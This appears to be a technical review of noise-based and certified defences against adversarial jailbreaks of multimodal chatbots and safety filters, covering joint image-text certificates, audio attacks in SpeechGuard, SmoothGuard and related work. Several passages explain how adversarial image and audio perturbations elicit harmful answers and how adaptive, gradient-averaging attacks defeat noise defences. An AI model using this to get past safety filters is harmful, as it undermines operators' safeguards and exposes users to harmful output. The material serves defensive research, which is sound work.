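Seferis and colleagues let the attacker change only the image in a request, but whoever sends the image usually writes the text too. Delattre and colleagues derive a certificate that covers any change to the image up to a given ℓ2 size, combined with any change to a given number of tokens in the text.

The certificate applies to the output of LLaVA-Guard, a safety filter that reads a picture, a text and a written policy and returns one word, "Safe" or "Unsafe". It guarantees that the smoothed filter keeps returning "Unsafe", which amounts to a refusal only if the operator blocks everything the filter flags. Certifying a filter is simpler than certifying a chatbot's refusal, because a one-word output needs no judge and takes far less time to generate than a full answer.

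Most of their tests use a picture and a text that are each harmless alone but harmful together, so checking them separately would find nothing wrong. One caption in their data, "Look how many people love you", is friendly by itself but would be cruel under a picture of an empty desert.

### Why separate guarantees do not add up

Certifying the picture with the text held fixed, and the text with the picture held fixed, does not guarantee protection when both change. This is because the worst case behind the theorem is found by ranking noisy copies by their likelihood ratio. If the text noise and the picture noise are independent, this ratio is the text ratio multiplied by the picture ratio, so the ranking depends on the product.

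The counterexample that Delattre and colleagues give has a noisy text with only two possible values, a and b. The attack leaves a as likely as before and makes b many times more likely, by a factor M. In the worst case, the filter flags every copy whose combined ratio is below some cutoff. When the text is a, this allows picture values up to a certain point. When the text is b, the factor M has already used up part of the allowance, so the picture cutoff moves back by an amount proportional to ln M. Two separate certificates would use the same picture cutoff for a and b, so they can't describe this arrangement. (Strictly, the ratios can't be 1 and M, because the probabilities after the attack would add up to more than one. The argument only needs the two ratios to differ.)

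A filter can withstand a change to the text or the image alone and still fail when both change. Suppose the noisy token is *a* in 75% of copies and *b* in 25%, and the attacker can reverse these shares, multiplying the first by 1/3 and the second by 3. Before the attack, the filter flags 90% of copies. If the attacker changes only the token, at least 70% are still flagged. If the attacker changes only the image, by an amount equal to the noise level σ, at least 61% are still flagged. A majority vote therefore flags the request in either case. If the attacker changes both, the flagged share can fall to 41.5%, in which case the majority vote no longer flags the request.

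The operator could get a valid joint guarantee by applying the two bounds in sequence. The Gaussian theorem also holds for the filter with the altered text, so the operator can start from 70% and then allow for a picture shift of σ, which leaves at least 32%. This bound is too pessimistic, since the true worst case is 41.5%, which the joint theorem gives exactly.

### One cutoff for words and pixels

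To add noise to the text, the defender keeps each eligible token with probability 1 − β and otherwise replaces it with a random other token from the vocabulary. Delattre and colleagues mostly use β = 0.25. The ratio for a noisy text depends only on how many positions match the original and how many match the attacker's version. The bound therefore depends on how many tokens the attacker alters, not on which words the attacker picks, so computing it doesn't require a search through possible texts.

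Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had already worked out the worst case for text-only filters in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. With text, many noisy copies share the same ratio. Finding the worst case is a fractional knapsack problem: groups of copies with the same ratio are counted as flagged, lowest ratio first, until the flagged copies add up to p, the share that the filter flags before the attack. The total usually reaches p partway through a group, so only part of that group is counted.

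Gaussian noise on the picture breaks the ties, because two copies with the same text still have different pictures. All copies can then be ranked by their combined ratio, and one number c fixes the cutoff. Let w_k be the share of noisy texts whose ratio is γ_k, and let r be the size of the change to the picture. The defender finds the c that satisfies

p = Σ w_k Φ( c − (σ/r) ln γ_k )

and puts it into

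worst-case flagged share = Σ w_k γ_k Φ( c − (σ/r) ln γ_k − r/σ ).

The first sum increases with c, so exactly one value of c satisfies the equation, and a computer can find it by repeatedly halving an interval. In the two-token example, c is 1.40. Delattre and colleagues also prove that the worst-case share never rises as r grows, so checking the largest allowed change is enough. If the attacker leaves the text alone, every γ_k is 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary Gaussian bound.

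A related kind of noise makes the result easier to read. Instead of replacing a token with a random one, the defender can mask it with a fixed blank. Chen and colleagues prove that the two kinds of noise give nearly the same certificate when the vocabulary is large. For masking, the equations can be solved by hand. If the attacker changes d tokens and the smoothed filter flags an input whenever the share of "Unsafe" copies exceeds a threshold τ, the certified image radius is

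r = σ [ Φ⁻¹( 1 − (1 − p)/β^d ) − Φ⁻¹( τ/β^d ) ].

Here β^d is the probability that the noise erases all d altered tokens. Only copies where this happens help the defender, because only they look the same whether or not the attacker changed the text. The filter must therefore flag more than a fraction 1 − β^d of the copies to get any certificate. At β = 0.25, this threshold is 75% for one altered token, 98.4% for three and 99.9% for five.

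The formula also shows that a majority vote cannot provide a guarantee for text, because even if the filter flagged every masked copy, the guaranteed share flagged after a one-token change would be only 25%. Delattre and colleagues set τ at 0.0046%, far below one half, so their smoothed filter flags an input when more than about one noisy copy in 22,000 is labelled "Unsafe".

### Results on hateful memes

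The main test uses Hateful Memes, a public collection of captioned pictures. Delattre and colleagues removed captions that LLaVA-Guard flagged on their own, used an editing model to erase the writing inside the images, and checked that each image alone was rated "Safe". They kept 400 image-caption pairs that the filter still labelled "Unsafe". In the main threat model, the attacker alters the picture and appends tokens to the text. Each certificate uses 10,000 noisy copies and an error rate of 0.01.

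The joint certificate covers a mean image radius of 3.76 when the attacker may also add one token, compared with 3.99 when only the image may change. It covers an average of 3.07 added tokens, compared with 3.26 for a certificate that protects only the text. These averages include only the roughly 100 pairs that at least one method could certify; including pairs on which every method failed would lower them.

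Delattre and colleagues do not state the noise level σ for these averages, but it can't be 0.5. At that level, the image radius would be only 3.61 even if all 10,000 copies agreed, and even with their very low threshold. The other level they tested is 1.0, and a separate table for that level also lists 3.07 tokens, so the averages almost certainly use σ = 1.0.

In their conference slides, Delattre and colleagues conclude that the joint certificate "loses little" compared with the separate ones. The small gap between the averages, 3.99 and 3.76, is weak evidence for that. Under the masking formula, covering one added token reduces any input's image radius by at least 0.76σ if the flagged share stays the same. At σ = 1.0 the averages should therefore differ by at least 0.76, but they differ by 0.23. Either the filter flagged different shares of copies under the two kinds of noise, or the averages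 cover different inputs. Either way, the gap doesn't measure how much protecting the text reduces the image radius.

The share of pairs certified at a fixed budget is more informative. The certificate covers an image change of size 0.5 together with three added tokens for 38% of pairs at σ = 0.5 and 36% at σ = 1.0. With five or more added tokens, almost no pairs remain certified, because under the masking formula, a pair facing five added tokens keeps its certificate only if at most two of its 10,000 copies are labeled "Safe".

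With stronger text noise, the guarantee covers more tokens but holds for fewer inputs. With β = 0.1, Delattre and colleagues certified 82% of examples for an average of 2.29 tokens. With β = 0.5, they certified 59% for an average of 4 tokens. At β = 1, the noise replaces everything the attacker appends, so the appended text has no effect. The examples certified at this setting reached eight tokens, the largest budget tested.

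### Added words and changed words

The guarantee is much weaker if the attacker can change any word rather than only add words at the end. The mean text budget then falls to 0.33 tokens for the joint certificate and 1.02 for text alone.

Part of this drop is due more to the task than to the method. Changing one or two words often makes a harmful combination harmless, and a good filter should then change its label. Chen and colleagues estimated this effect for 50 harmful text requests by marking the words each request needed to remain harmful. On average, a correct filter could keep its label through at most 2.12 token changes. Appended text can also make a request harmless, for example by asking the model not to answer. A very large text budget would therefore suggest that the filter also flags harmless requests.

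The text noise also reduces accuracy far more when it covers the whole text. With β = 0.25 and σ = 1.0, the smoothed filter caught 91% of harmful pairs when the noise affected only the appended region, but 33% when it affected every token. The image noise had little effect by comparison, partly because a denoising step cleans the image before it reaches the filter. Without image noise, the figures were 95% and 32%.

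The better results for added words assume that the defender knows where the original text ends and can add noise only to what follows. That is reasonable if, say, an application inserts a stranger's comment after its own fixed prompt, but not if the attacker types the whole message, because nothing marks the boundary. In their own test of appended text, Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by adding noise to everything after the first ten tokens, because a defender doesn't know where an attacker's addition begins. The operator of a chatbot open to the public would probably get results closer to the figures of 0.33 tokens and 33%.

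Pairs that are harmful only in combination are also uncommon. Delattre and colleagues ran the method without retuning on MM-SafetyBench, a broader collection of 1,680 harmful image–text inputs, and only 7.5% of those inputs met this condition. For that 7.5%, the mean image radius was 3.37 and the mean text budget was 3.62 tokens, so the results carry over to another source of examples.

A full joint certificate takes about 500 seconds per input on an Nvidia H100 processor, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone. Running LLaVA-Guard takes nearly all of this time, and the calculation takes less than a second. The default method is slower because it evaluates several text budgets. A variant that runs LLaVA-Guard on the noisy copies only once, with noise for up to eight added tokens, takes 44 seconds, but it reduces the mean image radius from 2.07 to 1.55 and the mean text budget from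 1.48 to 1.23.

### Keeping random pieces instead of adding noise

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had already introduced a joint certificate for several kinds of input. The defender keeps a small random selection of pieces from each input, such as pixels, video frames or stretches of audio, discards the rest, and takes a vote over many such selections. If an attacker alters only a few pieces, most selections contain none of the altered pieces.

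Wang and colleagues tested this on a model that recognises emotions from video and sound. Each selection kept 5 of 108 video frames and 1,000 of 79,380 audio frames. If an attacker changes eight video frames and eight audio frames, about 61% of selections miss all of the changes. The vote is then safe if the leading emotion is at least 78 percentage points ahead of the runner-up. More than 40% of test clips met this standard, while an older method that samples video and audio frames from a single pool certified none.

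Subsampling certified none of the memes at any setting. Delattre and colleagues treated text tokens and image patches as the pieces and tested about 100 image-text pairs that LLaVA-Guard flagged when it saw them whole. The filter flagged an average of 12% of selections when they kept half of the pieces, and 1.8% when they kept a twentieth.

They explain that an emotion shows in many frames, so a few are enough to recognise it, but a hateful meme may depend on one word and one detail of the picture. If the selection leaves out either one, the meme looks harmless. Keeping all of one input and a fifth of the other didn't help. Gaussian noise, by contrast, blurs the whole picture but leaves every part in place.

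The comparison has two weaknesses. Wang and colleagues trained their models on subsampled inputs because accuracy is low otherwise, but LLaVA-Guard had no such training. The threshold also seems to differ between the two methods. Delattre and colleagues report that none of the 100 pairs exceeded τ when half the pieces remained, but the average flagged share was 12%, which would be impossible if every pair were below 0.0046%. They must have used a higher cutoff here than for their own method.

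The conclusion probably holds despite the second problem. If the defender keeps half of the pieces, one altered token appears in half of the selections, so a certificate requires a flagged share above 50% even with a threshold near zero. At the other settings, the average flagged share was also below the level needed to certify against a single altered piece. It is still unknown whether a filter trained on partial inputs would do better.

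### An attack on the smoothed filter

Delattre and colleagues also attacked their own smoothed filter. The attack alternated between optimising the appended text and optimising the image, and directly targeted the share of noisy copies labelled "Safe". It was an averaging attack, but a small one that used 20 examples, 20 rounds of optimisation and 1,000 noisy copies to estimate each share.

| Attacker's budget | Copies labelled "Safe" |
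|---|---|
| Certified text and image budgets | 74% |
| Image budget 1.5 times as large | 75% |
| Image budget 3 times as large | 77% |
| Two more tokens | 76% |
| Four more tokens | 90% |

The certificate would be wrong if an attack within the certified budgets pushed the "Safe" share above 99.995%. At 74%, the attack was nowhere near this. (In one place, Delattre and colleagues define these percentages as the share of trials in which the attack crossed the threshold. That would mean the defence usually failed, so the reading in the table must be the intended one.)

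The test provides little evidence of how far the filter's robustness extends beyond the certificate. Tripling the image budget barely changed the result, which could mean that the filter is robust or that 20 rounds were too few to use the extra budget. There is no figure for the same inputs before the attack, so it's unclear how much of the 74% the attacker caused. 1,000 copies are also too few to distinguish a "Safe" share of 99.9% from one of 99.995%.

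After an attack within the certified budget, 74% of noisy copies were labelled "Safe" on average, so a majority vote would typically have let such inputs through. The smoothed filter still flagged them only because it needs so few "Unsafe" copies.

### What the low threshold does to the radius

The certified image radius depends heavily on τ. If the attacker changes only the image, the general-threshold formula gives r = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). With τ at 0.0046%, Φ⁻¹(τ) is −3.91, which adds 3.91σ to every radius. The table shows the radius at σ = 1 for several thresholds, and the most tokens any certificate could cover at β = 0.25. The last column uses the masking formula and assumes unlimited copies, nearly all of them flagged.

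| Threshold τ | Radius if half the copies are flagged | Radius if 99% are flagged | Most tokens covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0046% | 3.91 | 6.24 | 7 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 5.42 | 4 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.65 | 3 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 3.61 | 1 |
| 50% (majority vote) | 0 | 2.33 | 0 |

Nearly all of the reported average certified radius for images alone, 3.99, comes from the threshold. With this threshold, a filter that flips a coin to decide whether to flag each noisy copy would have a certified image radius of 3.91, whereas majority voting would give it none. At σ = 1.0, an input has a radius of 3.99 if the filter flags 53% of its noisy copies. Under majority voting, its radius would be 0.08.

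These radii are not comparable with those Seferis and colleagues report, which use a threshold of one half. Delattre and colleagues call their results "qualitatively stable" because certification changes in only one direction as τ changes. But certification can still fall to zero as τ rises, as Chen and colleagues found for text filters with β = 0.1, where any word could change. The mean certified budget was about 1.6 tokens at τ = 0.0046%, about 1.1 at 0.1% and zero at 10%, although the filters flagged about 95% of noisy copies in all three cases.

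Delattre and colleagues call the low threshold conservative. They are right that an attacker has to remove practically every "Unsafe" label to get through. They conclude that a certificate "demands a classifier that is highly confident" about the original input. This is true for changes to the text, since a certificate covering three tokens requires the filter to flag more than 98.4% of copies. But the coin-flipping filter shows that it's false for changes to the picture alone, where four "Unsafe" labels among 10,000 copies are enough for a small positive radius at 99% confidence.

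### False alarms

A threshold low enough to make harmful inputs hard to hide also makes the filter more likely to flag harmless ones. A holiday photo with an ordinary caption passes only if the filter mislabels fewer than about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies. An error rate of one in 1,000 would be excellent for a single run, but it makes the smoothed label "Unsafe". If the filter checks 10,000 copies, a single mistake puts the observed share at 0.01%, which is above the threshold.

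Delattre and colleagues report no false-alarm rate on harmless inputs. Their accuracy figures come only from harmful pairs that the filter had flagged before noise was added. They say they verified that Gaussian noise alone doesn't cause "Unsafe" labels, which is some reassurance, but they give no count. The filter's instructions to answer "Safe" when the intent is ambiguous may reduce false alarms.

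Chen and colleagues derived the threshold τ from a false-alarm check on a different system. They ran 100,000 noisy copies of each of a set of harmless text prompts through their filters. When none of a prompt's copies is flagged, the true share of noisy copies that the filter would flag is below 0.0046% with 99% confidence, and they used this bound as τ. They caution that this doesn't establish a false-alarm rate of zero for harmless prompts in general, because they used the same prompts to choose the threshold. Delattre and colleagues reused this threshold for another filter, which also receives noisy images, and report no new calibration.

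Without a false-alarm rate, the certified radii are hard to interpret. A filter that labels everything "Unsafe" would get the largest possible radius on every harmful input but be useless. Delattre and colleagues' filter is clearly better than that on single runs, since it labelled the pictures and captions "Safe" when they were given separately. Whether it is still better after smoothing depends on how rarely it labels noisy copies of harmless pairs "Unsafe".

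Measuring this would take more copies than they used. Even if none of 10,000 copies of a harmless input is flagged, the 99% upper confidence bound on the share flagged is 0.046%, ten times the threshold. Showing that one harmless input passes would take about 100,000 copies, or roughly 26 minutes on an H100 at the speed they report for image noise alone.

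## The view that added noise is a useful defence without a proof

Researchers added noise to pictures as a defence before anyone had proved that it worked. Cohen and colleagues credit Cao and Gong (2017) and Liu and colleagues (2018) with methods much like theirs but without guarantees. Many researchers who work on chatbots still use noise without a proof because it takes little computation. A certificate usually takes between 1,000 and 100,000 runs per request, while a single noisy pass takes one, the same as no defence. The operator also doesn't have to retrain the model or collect any data. An attacker's change is finely tuned to the exact input, so random noise can disrupt it while leaving the speech or picture clear enough to understand.

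### White noise over spoken requests

Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues at Amazon (2024) tested this idea in *SpeechGuard* on four chatbots that take spoken questions and answer in text. They built the chatbots from two open language models, Flan-T5 and Mistral, and trained them to refuse harmful requests. Fifteen people read 180 harmful questions aloud. For each recording that a chatbot refused, a white-box attack altered the audio for up to 100 steps, stopping as soon as the chatbot gave a harmful answer.

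The changes were about 60 dB below the speech, or a thousandth of its amplitude, and they worked on more than 90% of the recordings. The defence adds white Gaussian noise to the recording and runs the chatbot once. It reduced the attack success rate as follows:

| Chatbot | No noise | Noise at 60 dB | 48 dB | 30 dB | 24 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 90.3% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
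| Flan-T5, first trained to transcribe speech | 90.9% | 8.1% | 4.4% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Mistral, first trained to transcribe speech | 93.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| The same, with extra safety training on text | 93.9% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

The few remaining successes may have little to do with the attack. Peri and colleagues also added noise at 30 dB to unaltered recordings, three times each, and got at least one harmful answer for 0.6% to 7.3% of them, depending on the chatbot. These rates, divided by three, nearly match those in the 30 dB column.

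Noise at 60 dB is no louder than the attack, yet it undid more than nine attacks in ten. This is probably because the attack had found a very narrow region of recordings that get harmful answers, and the noise pushed the recording out sideways, in directions other than the attacker's. The noise can't have cancelled the attacker's change, because a five-second recording has 80,000 samples, and noise of the same total size as the attack moves the recording only about 1/280 as far along the attacker's direction. The attack also stopped at the first harmful answer, which left the recording at the edge of the region. Both weaknesses are specific to this attack, and an attacker who expects noise can look for a wider region.

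### What the noise did to ordinary questions

Peri and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the answer is both harmful and relevant to the question. A chatbot that misinterpreted every spoken question would therefore be rated perfectly safe, so they also asked 100 harmless questions and measured how many answers were helpful.

The best chatbot, Mistral with extra safety training, gave 81 helpful answers without noise, 73 with noise at 60 dB and 69 at 30 dB. The other Mistral chatbot fell from 79 to 70 at 60 dB and 71 at 30 dB, and the Flan-T5 chatbot in this test fell from 42 to 35 and then 30. Peri and colleagues describe the effect as not significant and put the loss at no more than 15% for the stronger chatbots. The 15% limit holds for the two Mistral models, but Flan-T5 lost more than a quarter of its helpful answers at 30 dB. They didn't measure helpfulness at 24 dB, the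 loudest noise in the attack tests.

A noise defence also needs a chatbot that still refuses harmful requests when noise is added. SpeechGPT, a public model, refused 158 of the harmful recordings when they were clean. With random noise and no attack, it gave a harmful answer in at least one of three tries on 20.3% of them at 30 dB and 22.2% at 60 dB. Since the louder noise, at 30 dB, did no more damage, part of the effect may come from asking three times. An operator should check whether refusals hold under noise before adding it to a model with weak safety training.

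### When the attacker knows about the noise

The results in the table come from attacks on the undefended chatbots, with the noise added afterwards. Peri and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack on one chatbot, the Flan-T5 model trained to transcribe speech, with the noise at 24 dB:

| | Attack success rate | Attacker's change, below the speech |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 90.9% | 60 dB |
| Noise at 24 dB, attacker unaware | 2.5% | about 60 dB |
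| Noise at 24 dB, attacker aware | 68.2% | 10 dB |

Defenders of this view can point out that the attack still failed on almost a third of the recordings and became much easier to hear. The change from 60 to 10 dB means that the amplitude of the added sound grew about 316 times, to roughly a third of the amplitude of the speech. The louder sound matters if the attacker has to avoid notice, for instance when hiding a command in a recording that someone else will play to their own assistant.

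Sceptics can reply that the 2.5% measured only how well the noise stops attackers who don't know about it. Someone who sends a harmful request to a chatbot from their own computer also doesn't care how the recording sounds. The 68.2% is a low estimate of what an attacker could do, because the attack again had only 100 steps. It had succeeded on about 60% of recordings after 50 steps, so more steps would probably have helped, as Peri and colleagues say.

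The 10 dB figure is weaker evidence for the defence than it looks. The attack had no limit on the size of the change and didn't try to keep it small. Peri and colleagues made each step ten times as large because they found the attack needed bigger steps to get past the noise. The figure therefore applies only to this attack, and a more careful one might succeed with a quieter change, especially if it averaged its gradients over many draws of the noise.

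On the other hand, some of the 68.2% may be due to luck. If the attack stopped at the first harmful answer, as it did in the main experiment, a recording could count as a success because of one favourable draw of the noise and then fail on the next draw. Peri and colleagues don't report how often the finished recordings succeed again with new noise.

### Attacks that must stay inaudible

A more recent study, *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026), tests the case that favours defenders most, where the attacker has to stay hidden. The target was a voice assistant that listens and speaks at the same time. The attacker could add only sounds that the speech would mask, according to a standard model of hearing. The attack used 1,000 steps and five restarts, which made it much more thorough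 than the one in *SpeechGuard*, and the attacker knew each defence and had full access to the model.

The attacker tried to get harmful answers by putting a specially computed three-second sound before each spoken request. Speech quality in the table is an automatic rating of how natural the assistant sounds when nobody is attacking it.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Speech quality |
|---|---|---|
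| None | 76.2% | 3.91 |
| Speech-enhancement filter | 44.6% | 3.84 |
| Training on noisy input | 33.0% | 3.78 |
| Smoothing the input | 24.4% | 3.62 |
| Training on attacked recordings | 15.8% | 3.70 |
| Shamsaie and Modarressi's method | 9.1% | 3.82 |

Smoothing the input stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, which is a good result against an informed attacker. But speech quality was the worst in the table, and the assistant's score for taking turns in conversation fell from 0.71 to 0.65.

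Shamsaie and Modarressi got better results by using noise only in training. They add noise to the waveform, making it loudest where the ear is least likely to notice it. They also add noise to the vectors that the assistant computes from the sound, before it rounds them to a fixed set of codes. Training then penalises the assistant when the noisy and clean versions lead to different responses. After training, the assistant runs once per input, without noise.

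This is good evidence that noise can make a model more robust without a proof, but training took about five days on 32 Nvidia H100 processors, which removes one of the main attractions of the practical approach. The attacker's sound also had to be inaudible, so the 9.1% doesn't apply to an attacker who can use audible sound.

Shamsaie and Modarressi report separately on a certified version that takes a vote over 1,000 noisy copies. Its guarantee covers none of the attacks they tested. A supporter of uncertified noise could fairly cite this as the reason to judge a defence by its measured results.

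### Ten answers and a vote

In *SmoothGuard*, Su, Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed a defence for pictures that uses more than one noisy pass but far fewer than the thousands a certificate usually needs. The chatbot answers ten times, once for each of nine noisy copies of the picture and once for a clean copy. The clean copy is meant to keep the final answer close to the usual one when there is no attack.

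A small language model then turns each of the ten answers into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, splits the vectors into two groups. The system returns the answer closest to the centre of the larger group. Su and colleagues expect most noisy copies to produce the normal answer, and any answers still influenced by the attacker to end up in the smaller group.

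They tested this with a noise level of 0.1 on harmful requests from seven categories of MM-SafetyBench. For each model, they computed one altered picture in advance, using a version of Qi and colleagues' attack, and attached it to every request. They used LlamaGuard-7B to judge which answers were harmful. For LLaVA-1.5, the average attack success rate fell from 41.4% to 23.5%. The rate for fraud fell from 51.3% to 16.9%, but the rate for sexual content fell only from 54.1% to 45.9%.

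For the newer Qwen2.5-VL, the rate of harmful answers fell by about half, from 3.5% to 1.8%. But the attack rarely worked on this model even without the defence, so the test is weak evidence of how well the defence would work against a strong attack.

The result for LLaVA-1.5 is also hard to interpret, because Su and colleagues don't report how often it answers the same requests with an innocent picture. If it answers about 23% of them anyway, the defence removed the whole effect of the attack, but if it normally refuses nearly all of them, more than half of the effect remains. On a subset of the requests, it answered 58.8% under attack without the defence, 30.9% at a noise level of 0.1 and 25.8% at 0.3, and more noise brought no consistent gain. This levelling off would be expected if LLaVA-1.5 answers about a quarter of those requests without any attack, but it could also mean that some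 of the attack survives heavy noise.

Taking a majority vote over noisy copies makes refusal more likely only if the chatbot already refuses more than half the time on a single noisy copy. If it refuses on 70% of noisy copies, a vote over nine copies will produce a refusal about 90% of the time. If it refuses on 40%, the vote will produce a refusal 27% of the time, which is worse than using a single noisy copy.

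Su and colleagues report no adaptive attack. Their attack image was computed for the undefended model, so their test corresponds to the 2.5% in *SpeechGuard*, not the 68.2%. The method is also meant to handle sound, but they leave those experiments to future work.

The defence did little harm to ordinary performance in these tests. On POPE, a set of 9,000 questions about which objects appear in a picture, Qwen2.5-VL did slightly better with the defence than without it, and LLaVA-1.5 did slightly worse. Both models' scores on open-ended questions barely changed. Qwen2.5-VL may have improved because the defence combines ten answers, which tends to remove occasional mistakes with or without noise.

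Other tests have found larger losses from much less noise. *Leave My Images Alone* (2026) describes a way to alter photographs so that a chatbot refuses to analyse them, and tests whether noise can undo the alteration. At a noise level of 0.02, the chatbot's accuracy on ordinary questions about clean pictures fell from 92% to about 80%. This doesn't contradict *SmoothGuard*'s result, because the test used different questions and had no vote or clean copy to reduce the effect of the noise. But it suggests that *SmoothGuard*'s small losses won't carry over to every model and task.

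### Why nine votes don't make a certificate

*SmoothGuard* looks like a small version of the certified method, with Gaussian noise, several copies and a majority. But it has far too few copies to prove anything at the usual confidence. The clean copy doesn't count, because it carries no noise. If all nine noisy copies lead to refusals, the lower bound on the refusal probability at 99.9% confidence is

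0.001^(1/9) ≈ 0.46.

This is below one half, so Cohen and colleagues' procedure would abstain. A tenth refusal would be just enough for a certificate, but at a noise level of 0.1 the certified radius would be only 0.0003.

Lowering the confidence to 99% doesn't help much. Nine refusals out of nine would then give a bound of 0.60 and a radius of 0.025, about the same as changing a single colour value by 6 steps out of 255. If one of the nine copies produced a harmful answer, the bound would fall to 0.46 and the procedure would abstain again.

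The clustering causes a separate problem because the theorem is about a label such as "refusal", but k-means groups answers by text similarity. It also always makes two groups, even when all ten answers say the same thing. Six refusals and four harmful answers might split into short and long answers instead of safe and harmful ones. The larger group could then contain both refusals and harmful answers, and the answer nearest its centre could be harmful even though most answers were refusals.

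### Noise inside the model

*Directional Embedding Smoothing for Robust Vision Language Models* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) adds noise to the vectors that represent visual and word tokens inside the model, rather than to the picture. The method makes several noisy versions of the whole sequence of vectors, and the model predicts the next token of the answer from each one. The most common prediction is added to every version, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Voting on each token produces a single text, so there is no need to compare finished answers.

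The researchers, at Mitsubishi Electric, compared two kinds of noise. Ordinary Gaussian noise moves each vector in a random direction. Directional noise only makes the vector longer or shorter. Directional noise gave a better balance between safety and accuracy, with these results on JailbreakV-28K, a collection of attacks on chatbots that accept pictures, and ScienceQA, a set of science questions:

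| Model | Attack success rate | With directional noise | ScienceQA accuracy | With directional noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) | 50.1% | 25.9% | 64.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 56.3% | 28.5% | 71.4% | 69.3% |

The added noise roughly halves the attack success rate and lowers accuracy by two or three points. But the operator has to tune the noise for each model, since the level that worked for Gemma was 85 times the level that worked for LLaVA. As with *SmoothGuard*, the tests used existing attacks that were not designed to counter the defence, and Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino list adaptive attacks as future work.

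Directional noise worked better in practice, but it also rules out the usual kind of certificate, however many noisy copies the operator runs. The proof depends on the overlap between the distributions of noisy copies before and after the attack. With directional noise, all the copies of a vector lie on one line through the origin. If the attacker turns the vector even slightly, its copies lie on a different line, and the two lines meet only at the origin. With no overlap, a model could refuse on every copy before the attack and comply on every copy after it.

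### Noise compared with repairing the model's activations

If the aim is a good measured result rather than a proof, noise should be judged against every other practical defence. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) compares noise with defences that change a chatbot's activations, the numbers its internal units produce while processing an input.

The method, activation patching, identifies the units whose activations change most when an attacker alters a recording. It then replaces the activations of the most sensitive 5% to 20% with the values they would have for the clean recording. In real use the operator doesn't have the clean recording, so a noise-removal program has to approximate it.

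The tests of the defences used Qwen2-Audio and recordings altered to get harmful answers from it. Usefulness is a score from 1 to 10 for answers to ordinary questions about audio. The last column shows the share of words the model gets wrong when it transcribes clear speech.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Usefulness | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 6.77 | 2.6% |
| White noise, lowest level | 97.6% | 5.96 | 7.3% |
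| White noise, middle level | 98.6% | 5.47 | 15.6% |
| White noise, highest level | 95.9% | 5.25 | 27.9% |
| Noise removal alone | 99.2% | 6.28 | 3.4% |
| Patching 5% of language-model units | 96.3% | 6.80 | 3.2% |
| Patching 20% of language-model units | 99.1% | 6.83 | 3.7% |

Noise blocked nearly all the attacks, as in *SpeechGuard*, but it did much more damage to ordinary use than the alternatives. The comparison is somewhat unfair because even the quietest noise tested was loud, at about 2% of the full range of the recording. For speech at a typical volume, that is less than 20 dB below the speech. Peri and colleagues had blocked most attacks with noise 48 or 60 dB below the speech. Djanibekov and colleagues report no results for noise that quiet, which might have blocked almost as many attacks with much less damage to ordinary use.

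The comparison also favours patching. In the safety test, the activations came from the original recording, before the attacker had altered it, which no operator would have. In the usefulness tests, they came from the noise-removal program. The table therefore reports the safety of an ideal version of patching and the usefulness of a realistic one. Noise removal alone blocked 99.2% of the attacks without using the original recording, so a realistic version of patching may well work, but the experiment didn't measure its safety. Patching also takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary run, while adding noise takes almost none.

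Djanibekov and colleagues argue that their defences hold up against a very capable attacker, since the attack used gradients from the chatbot. But the attacker computed those gradients on the undefended chatbot, and the table has no results for an attacker who plans for the noise, the noise removal or the patching. The researchers also identified harmful answers by looking for set phrases, so a garbled reply counts as a blocked attack. This probably favours noise most, since noise garbles the most speech.

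### Is anyone using it?

A brief search of system cards and AI lab papers from 2026 found no description of a deployed model that votes over noisy copies of its input. This is weak evidence that no such model exists, because companies usually describe their safeguards only in outline.

They describe other kinds of safeguards. OpenAI's 2026 account of the safety work on its Astra model lists refusals learned in training, classifiers that detect misuse, analysis of past use, and action against people who abuse the system. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its tests of cyberattack jailbreaks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, and attributes the improvement to new training techniques.

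OpenAI's April 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a separate model that checks the text and images going into the image generator and the pictures coming out. An operator could add noise in front of such a monitor, much as Delattre and colleagues did with LLaVA-Guard. But checking the output has an advantage over adding noise, because it can catch a harmful result even when the attacker relied on clever wording rather than altered pixels.

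## The view that noise only hides attacks, tested by attackers who average over it

Most of the evidence for uncertified noise defences comes from attacks computed on an undefended model. When Peri and colleagues let the attacker account for the noise, the attack's success rate rose from 2.5% to 68.2%. Sceptics expect attacks on other noise defences to improve in the same way. They argue that noise leaves harmful pictures and recordings close to harmless ones and only disrupts the method researchers use to find them.

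A noisy defence gives a gradient-based attack a different gradient on every run. A step that makes compliance more likely on one noisy copy may make it less likely on the next. The attack makes little progress before it runs out of steps, so the researchers report a low success rate. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists this as one of three ways a defence can mask gradients. The other two are operations with no usable gradient, such as rounding, and very long computations in which the gradient shrinks to almost zero or grows too large to use.

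### Attacking the average

An averaging attack gets around the randomness. Let L(z) be a smooth measure of how close the model is to complying when it receives the noisy copy z, for instance the probability it gives to a compliant opening. The attacker looks for a change δ that raises the average of L over the noise η. The defender draws η from the same distribution whatever the attacker does, so the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients:

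∇ E[ L(x + δ + η) ] = E[ ∇L(x + δ + η) ].

The attacker can't compute this average exactly but can estimate it from m draws of the noise, with an error that shrinks as 1/√m. Suppose the gradients from any two draws have a correlation of 0.08. The gradient from a single draw then has a correlation of 0.28 with the true average direction, too low for steady progress. Averaging 10 draws raises the correlation to 0.68, and averaging 100 raises it to 0.95.

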